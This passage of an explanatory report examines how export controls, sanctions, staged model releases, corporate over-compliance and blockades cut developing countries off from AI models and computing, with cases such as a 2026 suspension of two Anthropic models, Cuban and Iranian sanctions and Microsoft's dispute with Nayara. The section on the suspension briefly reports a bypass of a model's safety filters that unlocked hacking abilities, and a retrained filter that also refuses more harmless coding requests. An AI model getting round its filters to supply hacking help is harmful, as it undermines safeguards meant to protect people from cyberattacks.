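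The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that asking users for a passport would not have been enough, because many companies build a model into sales platforms and coding tools that automatically send it requests on behalf of staff in several countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

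More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. The next day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and talks continued almost daily after that. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence and criteria he had used. On 23 June an American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order.

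The US first relaxed its restrictions on Friday 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. The annex listed around 100 organisations, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained off limits. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

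On Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Chosen Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | About 100 approved organisations |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Chosen partners, with American ones readmitted first |

### Why the government acted, and why Anthropic objected

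Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

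Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the government followed a transparent process set out in law.

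Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration attack, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result and ran the tests itself. If the result is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could already have obtained that attack without using an American model.

The government has a better case if it was worried about ways around Fable 5's filters that nobody had yet found. Only the filters kept users from using the hacking abilities for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way to unblock a wide range of those abilities.

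Neither argument explains very well why the ban was so broad. Anthropic already did not offer its models in China or Russia. The government may have feared that intelligence services would pose as customers elsewhere, but that would have justified checking suspicious accounts before banning every foreigner. Anthropic had also already refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This dispute is a reason to suspect the government's motive, although Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act.

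Anthropic regained permission by training a new filter and promising the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about bypasses. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Foreign governments had no control over these steps. The directive cut off their citizens but contained no demands for the governments to meet, so it was a denial of access rather than an attempt to coerce them.

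### What the shutdown meant for India

According to the Indian news site The Wire, India accounts for 5.8 per cent of the use of Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, second only to the United States. Two of the country's largest software companies had recently signed agreements with Anthropic. Outlook Business's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* reports that Tata Consultancy Services was to give 50,000 employees access to Claude, and that Infosys had announced in February that it would build business products on Claude.

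The Indian government first treated Mythos as a threat. In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told banks to strengthen their cyber defences and coordinate with CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, amid worldwide concern that the model could exploit software bugs. By early June some Indian agencies and companies were evaluating Mythos for their own defence. The shutdown came days after the press reported that they had been admitted to the programme.

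Neehar Pathare, who heads the cybersecurity company 63SATS Cybertech, said in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* that the withdrawal created a "dangerous asymmetry of defence". In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, he said that Indian banks and payment companies had been designing automated security tests around the models. Without them, he said, fixing a vulnerability would again take weeks instead of hours.

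The immediate loss was probably smaller than this suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for a bank to come to depend on it, and the test systems Pathare described were still being designed. The Wire identifies the version opened to India as Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the Indian testers may have kept their access.

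The shutdown did more damage to plans for the future. Aakrit Vaish, founder of the Indian AI investment platform Activate, said that it "completely changes things" for Indian thinking about sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop and run itself. Pratyush Kumar, co-founder of Sarvam AI, wrote that anyone who relies on a technology with "external control loops" must accept being vulnerable. Sarvam develops Indian models and stands to gain if customers agree, but the June events support his point. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers also had no contractual remedy.

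The rules also affected Indians differently depending on their employer. American companies run large offices in India, known as global capability centres. The New Indian Express' *US curbs access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* warned that these companies might have to block their Indian staff. The letter of 26 June eased that problem for approved organisations, because the exemption covered their foreign employees. By its wording, an Indian engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 from that date, but one at an Indian bank could not.

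No other developing country got better treatment. Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* notes that the order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice by which BIS tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. BIS does not have to publish a rule first, and other companies may not know that the letter exists. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick invoked:

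- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

The Commerce Department had not used the first power before, according to an export control expert quoted by Reuters. The second is tied to a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

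Inside the United States, the ban relied on the deemed export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as exporting the designs to India, and the company may need a licence.

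A deemed export occurs only if the company releases controlled technology, and it is doubtful that a chatbot's user receives any. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. It had also stated in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software without any transfer of technology or source code is not an export. The argument is much weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because they handle the technology itself.

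The government could reply that a model's answers can be used to copy it. In a process called distillation, a rival developer puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export.

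Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item, and the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying the controlled items their answers could help someone make.

The four members of Congress questioned whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had applied the same test to other companies' models.

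A week after Legion LegalTech went to court, the government withdrew the requirement that the company was challenging. Doubts about the law had not delayed the shutdown, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it misjudged the law. Foreign customers therefore cannot count on keeping a service just because the legal grounds for withdrawing it are weak.

### What power remains after the weights control

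The export control on model weights, numbered 4E091, ended with the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. It covered transfers of the model file itself, such as when a developer installed a copy in a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied it to certain advanced closed models but not to open-weight ones.

The removal makes it easier for an American developer to place a model's weights in a friendly country, because weights without their own entry on the control list generally need a licence only for an embargoed destination or a prohibited user. The removal does little to protect customers who use a model online, because Lutnick did not rely on 4E091 in June. Both powers he invoked remain in force, so he or a successor could send another letter at any time.

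The November rule may even have strengthened the government's position. WilmerHale notes that it contains a new "is informed" provision, which lets BIS require licences for specified items going to particular people or places. The rule concerns chips, and it is uncertain whether BIS could apply the provision to a model. The rule also relies on the claim that BIS may regulate remote access to computing power, which is close to the claim BIS made about models in June.

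US export rules for advanced AI chips already affect some model providers indirectly. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rules' data-centre limits cover customers that provide models to companies from arms-embargoed countries. A model company in Singapore with many Chinese clients could therefore lose its rented chips.

BIS could also write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency might use 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list, to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Foreign buyers would then at least know in advance which models they might lose.

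### Supported countries and company ownership

Most refusals to serve a country require no letter from the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places where they offer their models, and they turn away customers elsewhere. In 2025, all three lists left out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba. The lists differed on other countries. For instance, OpenAI and Google offered their models to developers in Sudan, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Anthropic did not list those countries. All three companies are subject to the same US law, so at least part of the difference must come from their own policies.

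A provider's list of supported countries may have little effect until the provider enforces it. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers' software in China and other unlisted places from connecting to its models. Some developers had been using the service for months, and the company warned them about two weeks before the cut-off.

In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur therefore cannot use Claude, although Anthropic serves Malaysia. OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries at the time were based on the customer's location. In a developing country with a lot of Chinese investment, Anthropic's ownership test has a wider effect, because it can exclude employers that the government regards as local businesses.

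### Staged release

A developer can also keep a model from most countries by releasing it first to customers it chooses. Anthropic began Project Glasswing with a small group of partners and announced in early June 2026 that it would add about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Among developing countries, India gained a place, according to an NDTV Profit report cited by The Wire, though Anthropic's announcement had not mentioned India. A government outside the programme thus had no easy way to learn who was in it or how to join.

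The US government increasingly influences who gets new AI models first. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. On 26 June, after talks with officials, OpenAI limited three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and said it did not want such reviews to become the norm.

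Waiting a few weeks for a better chatbot is a minor inconvenience for a bank in Lagos, but waiting for a model that finds software vulnerabilities is more serious. Attackers may get similar tools in the meantime, and banks with early access can repair their systems first. The wait can also be long. When Anthropic released upgraded models on 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

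Staged release can also keep foreign users from accessing a model after a formal export control ends. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return for users worldwide the next day. However, it had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the US government on when its foreign partners could regain access.

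## Financial sanctions and companies that go further than the law requires

Financial sanctions can cut people off from AI without mentioning it, because sanctions law can forbid companies from selling an AI service or processing payments for it. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs American sanctions, has no separate rules for AI. OFAC's ordinary rules can already cover cloud computing, software subscriptions and API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

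### How a sanction reaches a user

Comprehensive sanctions prohibit most dealings with a whole country. Under the American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, a US company needs an exemption or a licence to sell almost anything there. List-based sanctions apply to particular people and organisations, wherever they are. Americans may not do business with anyone on OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals List, and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. The ban also covers any company in which listed persons together own at least half, as Legal 500's *OFAC Issues New Cuba Sanctions Program And Amends The CACR* (2026) notes. A Kenyan software firm could therefore lose its American cloud account because of its shareholders, even though the United States does not sanction Kenya.

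When a customer tells a bank to wire money to a listed person, the bank should freeze the money and report it within ten business days, according to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The sender generally needs a licence to get the money back.

Sanctions bar American companies from providing certain IT consultancy, support and cloud services that ultimately benefit anyone in Russia, even through a reseller in Dubai or Kazakhstan. Legal 500 warns that this matters especially for AI, because a foreign company can easily pass a digital service on to users unknown to the American provider.

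Secondary sanctions can punish companies with no connection to the United States for dealing with a target of US sanctions, by cutting them off from the US financial system and market. Mondaq's *A Tale Of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026) reports that the Treasury extended these sanctions to five more sectors of Iran's economy, including technology, on 24 August 2026. The blog post *October 1, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) reproduces guidance from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, under which a foreign company risks being added to the US sanctions list if it knowingly takes part in a "significant" transaction for goods or services used in a targeted sector. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant payments for a company on that list risk losing the correspondent accounts at American banks through which they make dollar payments.

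Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures* (2026) reports that on 28 August the US Treasury proposed barring the Emirati branches of Egypt's Banque Misr from American correspondent accounts, and that a week later it blocked Turkey's Golden Global Bank.

OFAC can also fine an American company that did not know it was serving a sanctioned customer. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Actual fines are often much lower. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $2.98 million for 1,339 apparent violations, in which it and its subsidiaries supplied software and services to blocked Russian companies and to users in Crimea, Cuba, Iran and Syria. In some of these sales, resellers had not told Microsoft who the final customer was.

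### Exemptions on paper

The American rules for Cuba and Iran leave gaps for internet communication, education and humanitarian trade, although OFAC narrowed them in August and September 2026. This was the position at the start of December:

| | Cuba | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Internet communication | Cloud and API services that support it, in most circumstances | Messaging, e-learning, automated translation and the cloud services behind them |
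| Education | Some activities of US universities and supervised exchanges; no professional conferences in Cuba | Main licences for academic exchange, teaching and conferences suspended |
| Humanitarian trade | Food and medicine, under conditions | Food, medicine and medical devices |
| Other activities | Case-by-case licence | Case-by-case licence, with a presumption of denial |

OFAC's guidance on Cuba lists virtual machines, software and computing infrastructure among the permitted cloud services. Mr. Sanctions' *September 29, 2026* (2026) reproduces the later changes to education and travel. American graduate students, for instance, may still do noncommercial research in Cuba, but it must concern Cuba and count towards their degree, so a machine-learning project with Cuban colleagues would probably not qualify.

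The August suspension did not affect the Iranian communications exemption, which is not among the five licences listed in OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026). The exemption, reproduced in *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.540*, permits services "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet" but does not mention language models. An Iranian who uses a chatbot for translation or online lessons has a fair claim to it, but a start-up that rents GPUs to train a model on factory data has a weak claim unless the work supports another permitted transaction.

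Syria no longer depends on such exemptions. President Trump ended the main sanctions programme in June 2025, and the State Department removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 24 August 2026 (Mr. Sanctions, *August 24, 2026*, 2026). Sanctions on particular people remain.

### Trying to buy AI in Havana, Tehran and Damascus

US law largely allows a private start-up in Havana to use an American cloud account for an online service such as a learning platform. The University of Havana, a state institution, is more restricted because OFAC permits only certain internet services for organisations that the Cuban government controls.

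Paying for cloud services is harder. Private entrepreneurs in Cuba had been able to run American bank accounts from the island since 2024, but on 30 September 2026 OFAC required banks to block those accounts, according to Infobae's *El gobierno de Estados Unidos ordena bloquear las cuentas de emprendedores cubanos* (2026). Cubans may still hold a more limited account that receives payments for permitted business and sends the money on to Cuba, but they cannot use it to pay for cloud services.

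If a customer in Cuba turns to a European cloud company that charges in dollars, the payment will probably pass through an American bank. National Law Review's *OFAC Broadens Cuba Sanctions and Restricts Payments and Travel* explains that American banks must now reject Cuba-related transfers that begin and end outside the United States. A payment in euros could avoid American banks, but the European bank would still have to consider an order of May 2026 that exposes foreign banks to sanctions for significant transactions with people blocked under it.

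A start-up in Tehran cannot buy a paid model subscription directly from the main American developers, because they do not offer their models in Iran. It could ask a reseller in Dubai to buy one. The American developer would then risk a penalty for serving a customer it does not know it has, and the reseller would risk secondary sanctions for supplying Iran's technology sector.

An American company could instead apply for a licence. The software platform GitHub did so after restricting Iranian developers' accounts in 2019, and announced in January 2021 that it had permission to restore full service. OFAC guidance updated in 2024 still encouraged applications for projects that support internet freedom in Iran. Since 10 September 2026, however, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) has set a presumption that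 applications will be denied, except where the law requires approval or in circumstances such as a risk to life or the environment.

Export controls are the first obstacle to buying a GPU server, because Cuba and Iran are arms-embargoed countries. The Iranian communications exemption includes some hardware, but OFAC ties much of it to a published list, mainly of consumer devices such as phones and laptops. A dealer in Istanbul who already has a server in stock might sell it anyway. One server may not be a "significant" transaction, but OFAC has set no amount below which a seller is safe.

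People who give expert help to companies in sanctioned countries also risk penalties. On the day OFAC changed its licensing policy, it announced a $1,427,230 settlement with a person who had advised a leading Iranian software company, received dividends from Iran and bought property there.

An American company can now generally sell a cloud account or a subscription to a start-up in Damascus, if neither the start-up nor its owners are on a sanctions list. But companies are not obliged to return, and the main American AI developers still excluded Syria in 2025, the year the main sanctions programme ended. Syrian banks also have to find foreign banks willing to carry their payments. Export controls on advanced chips will stay strict for as long as Syria remains in Country Group D:5.

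### Why companies refuse lawful customers

Over-compliance can be a sensible business decision. Take an illustrative calculation in which every figure except the fine is invented. A Cuban customer pays $20 a month for a model, which gives the provider $60 a year in profit before sanctions checks. Checking the customer costs $50. One customer in 2,000 turns out to be somebody the provider may not serve, and each such mistake costs the 2025 maximum of $377,700. The expected annual result per customer is

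$$60 - 50 - \frac{377{,}700}{2{,}000} \approx -179 \text{ dollars}$$

To break even, the provider would have to make no more than one mistake per 37,770 customers.

Assuming the maximum fine is pessimistic, however. Microsoft's 2023 settlement came to about $2,226 per apparent violation. If the provider assumes a fine of that size, the expected fine per customer falls to $1.11, leaving a profit of $8.89. Serving Cuba is then profitable, but the provider would need more than 5,600 customers there to recover the cost of a $50,000 legal review of the Cuban rules within a year. For a small country, the fixed cost of working out what the law allows may therefore matter more than the fines. Each payment also has to pass through several banks, which make similar calculations, and any one of them can block it.

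Sudden policy changes give companies more reason to be cautious. The United States temporarily eased restrictions on Iranian oil on 22 June 2026 and withdrew the permission by early July, according to National Law Review's *United States Reverses Course on Iran* (2026). In October 2026 American agencies seized 90 biodiesel shipments bound for Cuba, although the exporters said the fuel was going to licensed private users under an existing exemption. Legal 500 cites the seizures as evidence that relying on long-standing permissions has become uncertain. A cloud company's lawyers may well conclude the same about the communications exemption.

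### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Large customers in unsanctioned countries can lose service too. Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's state oil company Rosneft, has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned it over Russia's war in Ukraine, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company.

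Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara's employees lost Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging and meeting software, and that the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff for a temporary replacement. Nayara also said it could not access its own data or use tools it had already paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

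Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* says Microsoft suspended Nayara's services on Monday 28 July, while the news aggregator Particle.news' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing* puts the suspension around 22 July. The earlier date seems more likely, because Nayara had already prepared a petition by the 28th, when the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft.

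The court scheduled a hearing for 30 July. Shortly before it began, Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services, according to The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025). The court then closed the case. Nayara said the court had closed it "in favour of Nayara Energy", according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Because the services were already back, the closure probably settled very little about whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut them off.

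Nayara argued that the suspension had no basis in Indian or American law, but this does not settle whether EU law required it. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and any business done wholly or partly there, so a multinational with European subsidiaries and data centres may have to obey them when it serves a customer in India. Microsoft may have read the law correctly at first, or it may have gone further than the law required. In its statement, reported in Bizz Buzz's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara Energy amid EU sanctions*, the company said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the European Union.

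The sanctions did greater damage to Nayara's refining, and restoring its email service could not fix that. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the company had to scale back its refinery because it lacked fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

India's foreign ministry had responded to the EU measures by repeating that India does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions. The dispute showed that this position gives little protection when the supplier is subject to another government's authority. In October 2025 India's education ministry told its officials to use office software from the Indian company Zoho, citing self-reliance. It is unclear how much Nayara's experience influenced the order.

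### The International Criminal Court's prosecutor

Nayara's case followed a similar dispute in The Hague. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss service Proton Mail, and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked.

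Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, and said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan, the sanctioned official, being disconnected. Both accounts can be true if Khan lost his account and the court kept the rest, but Microsoft's wording does not make clear who decided to disconnect him. American law gave Microsoft a clearer reason to disconnect Khan than European law gave it to disconnect Nayara, because Microsoft is an American company and Khan was personally on the American sanctions list. The British banks are a better example of over-compliance, since Britain had not sanctioned him.

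### What researchers have measured

The best measurements concern websites and predate modern chatbots. In *403 Forbidden* (2018), Allison McDonald and colleagues tested 10,000 popular websites from 177 countries. To distinguish blocking by website owners from government censorship, they looked for the distinctive pages that large hosting companies display when an owner has blocked a country. Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia had the highest rates of blocking by owners. Finance and banking sites were especially likely to block these countries, and the researchers thought American sanctions were probably the cause. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in October 2017, so some companies may have kept blocking the country after the law changed.

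Measurements of blocked websites rarely show why they are blocked. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) lists sanctions on Cuba and Iran among the possible reasons, alongside fraud prevention and the cost of serving unprofitable markets. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018) could not determine the cause of most of the blocking it measured. Websites can return the code 451 when they withhold content for legal reasons, but few do. *ICLab* (2019), a study of internet censorship, found only 23 sites that returned the code, and at least six of those cases involved requests from Turkey and Russia rather than sanctions.

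Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about half the AI market in Cuba and around a quarter in both Iran and Syria, far above its share in most Western countries. This is consistent with people turning to Chinese models when American companies refuse to serve them, but does not prove it, because DeepSeek's models are also free and Microsoft sells competing products. Nobody appears to have measured how much sanctions reduce AI use in Cuba or Iran. Doing so would require separating the effect of sanctions from the effects of low incomes, power cuts and domestic censorship.

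### Security aims and civilian costs

The case for sanctions is strongest where ordinary purchases supply a military programme. Mondaq describes a network that the Treasury listed in August 2026 for using front companies to obtain sensitive technology for Iran's Malek Ashtar University of Technology and other users linked to the defence ministry. A cloud provider that sees only a university's name and a payment from Dubai cannot easily tell such a buyer from a medical school. Refusing both is crude, but it makes it harder for the network to obtain technology.

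The American aim in Cuba is political. US law calls for a transition to representative democracy, and the May 2026 order also targets people responsible for repression. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes the accompanying pressure as an attempt to end Communist rule. It also reports rolling blackouts across the island, which it attributes to the oil blockade. The blackouts therefore don't show the effect of financial sanctions, but they mean that a Cuban programmer who overcomes every legal obstacle may still have no electricity.

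Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot estimated in a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health* that unilateral sanctions caused about 564,000 deaths a year, based on data from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. The estimate depends on statistical methods for separating the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that provoke them. Lost access to AI would account for almost none of these deaths.

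Restrictions on education bear more directly on access to AI, and the security argument for them is weaker. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Increases Sanctions Pressure On Iran Through "Operation Economic Outcast"* (2026) explains that the Iranian licences OFAC suspended in August had allowed American universities to run exchanges with Iranian ones and non-profit groups to teach literacy in Iran. A computer science exchange could conceivably help a weapons laboratory, but a literacy class could not, and OFAC could have kept that permission without helping any of the procurement networks it listed the same day.

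## Blockades and attacks on data centres, power and cables

In 2025 and 2026 the United States seized oil tankers off Venezuela, cut off most of Cuba's oil and blockaded Iran's ports. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. People lost computing power or internet access as a side effect of conflicts over oil revenue, nuclear enrichment and political control, and none of these cases shows an attempt to deprive a developing country of AI. Iran's attacks come closest to such an attempt because they hit cloud computing on purpose, but Iran was retaliating against the United States, and both host countries are rich.

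### When a blockade is lawful

Under the law of naval warfare, a blockade applies to all ships, whatever they carry. Huntley (2026), in *The Serious but Not Literal Blockade*, explains that only a state in an armed conflict may impose one, and only on its enemy. Two expert manuals, the San Remo Manual of 1994 and the Newport Manual of 2025, set out the rules in detail, but neither is binding.

*A Blockade by the Book* (Rogiers, 2026) applies these rules to the American blockade of Iran. The blockading state must declare when the blockade starts, which coast it covers and how long neutral ships have to leave. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, made this declaration on 12 April 2026 and gave neutral ships in Iranian ports 24 hours to leave.

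The blockade must also be effective, which means that ships trying to pass run a real risk of capture, even if a few slip through. By 1 June American forces had turned back 121 ships, disabled five and seized three. They must also treat ships of every flag alike. Huntley warns that a deal to let Iranian oil through to China would make the blockade unlawful.

A blockade also may not close neutral ports. President Trump first announced a blockade of the whole Strait of Hormuz, which would have shut the Gulf ports of six neutral states. CENTCOM then limited the operation to Iran's ports and coast in *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026). Rogiers considers the blockade lawful because of that change, but he does not judge whether the war itself was lawful. SCSPI, a Chinese think tank, disputes the blockade's legality in *Why the U.S. "Blockade" of Iran Lacks Legal Foundation*,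 but its argument about neutral ports applies to Trump's announcement, not to the narrower order.

A state may not use a blockade solely to starve civilians. The San Remo Manual also requires it to let food and medical supplies through when civilians are short of them. The two manuals differ on whether a blockade becomes unlawful if it harms civilians out of proportion to its military benefit. The American notice allowed humanitarian cargo after inspection. A hospital could plausibly ask for generator fuel under such an exception, but would struggle to show that an AI server was essential to survival.

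An embargo is only a ban on trade, which a government can enforce against its own companies without sending a warship. Other countries' ships can still sail to the target. A state at war also has a separate power to stop merchant ships on the high seas and search them for contraband, meaning goods that help its enemy fight. If it wanted to stop only AI servers, it would probably use this power, because a blockade halts nearly all shipping.

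The legal basis was much weaker off Venezuela. American forces seized the tanker Skipper on 10 December 2025, and six days later Trump announced a "total and complete blockade" of sanctioned oil tankers. He left it unclear whether he meant a military blockade or tougher law enforcement, according to Axios' *Trump's Venezuela blockade fuels new legal uncertainty* (2025). PBS's *Trump's blockade of sanctioned Venezuelan oil raises new questions about legality* reports that the administration accused President Nicolás Maduro's government of using oil profits to fund drug trafficking. UN experts quoted in JURIST's *UN experts denounce US ship seizures near Venezuela as 'maritime blockade'* (2025) said that no state has a right to enforce unilateral sanctions with an armed blockade. On 20 December American forces went beyond the blockade's announced limits by boarding the Centuries, which was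 not under sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *US Pursuit of Third Oil Tanker Deepens Venezuela Blockade* (2025).

Venezuela exports oil, so the campaign threatened its income more than its electricity. There is no sign that it disrupted computing. *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review of outages in early 2026 by the internet company Cloudflare, lists none in Venezuela. Cloudflare's review of the following quarter, *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), reports one in June, after two earthquakes. Neither review lists every outage.

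### What a blockade can stop

AI servers are so valuable for their weight that a buyer can easily afford to fly them in. Take a data centre that draws 10 megawatts, small by the standards of frontier AI but large for most developing countries. Suppose it uses Nvidia's 72-chip racks. In 2025 one of these weighed about 1.36 tonnes, cost roughly $3 million and drew about 130 kilowatts. If cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent to the power demand, the site can run

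$$\frac{10{,}000}{130 \times 1.3} \approx 59 \text{ racks}$$

Together they contain about 4,250 chips, weigh 80 tonnes and cost $177 million. A large cargo plane can lift about 100 tonnes, so one or two flights could carry them all. Even at $10 a kilogram, the freight would cost about $800,000, less than 0.5 per cent of the price.

Now suppose that the grid fails and the site runs on diesel generators. A large generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so the site needs

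$$10{,}000 \times 24 \times 0.27 = 64{,}800 \text{ litres a day}$$

That is about 54 tonnes of fuel a day, or over 1,600 tonnes a month. In a day and a half, the generators would burn diesel weighing more than all the racks. Supplying this one small data centre by air would take a cargo flight every other day.

A blockade can therefore do far more damage to the power supply than to the supply of chips. How much depends on where the electricity comes from. Cuba burns oil to generate most of its power, so a fuel shortage reaches its computers quickly. Ethiopia and Paraguay rely on hydropower, and a data centre there could keep running without imported fuel. (Both are also landlocked, so a blockade would have to close a neighbour's ports.)

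A blockade would hamper construction and repair even where the power stayed on. The biggest grid transformers weigh more than 200 tonnes, generally travel by ship and can take years to replace. Industrial cooling units are lighter but bulky, and a large site needs dozens. A blockaded country might be able to fly in new chips but have no working data centre in which to run them.

To stop the chips as well, the blockading state would have to control the air and land routes. Huntley notes that a blockade can cover aircraft if the state warns aircrews, but turning back cargo planes is more dangerous than refusing an export licence. Land routes are harder to control than air routes. On 7 November 2026 CENTCOM set up a 20-person task force to stop weapons, sanctioned goods and "dual-use tech" from crossing Iran's borders and the Caspian Sea, according to Israel National News' *US CENTCOM* (2026).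 Advanced chips generally count as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. However, CENTCOM did not mention AI and said the purpose was to keep Iran's Revolutionary Guards from obtaining arms and revenue.

### Cuba's oil and Iran's ports

The fuel cut-off in Cuba began as a threat. KIOS's *Cuba hit by island-wide blackout as energy crisis deepens* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Trump warned he would impose tariffs on any country that sold or supplied oil to the island. A tariff threat is economic coercion and needs no warships, though people commonly call the result a blockade. By 13 March, President Miguel Díaz-Canel was saying that no oil had reached Cuba for three months, *Trump muses over ‘taking Cuba’ as island’s power grid collapses* (Oppmann and Rios, 2026) reports.

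The grid collapsed three times that month. Cloudflare measured the effect on Cuba's internet traffic:

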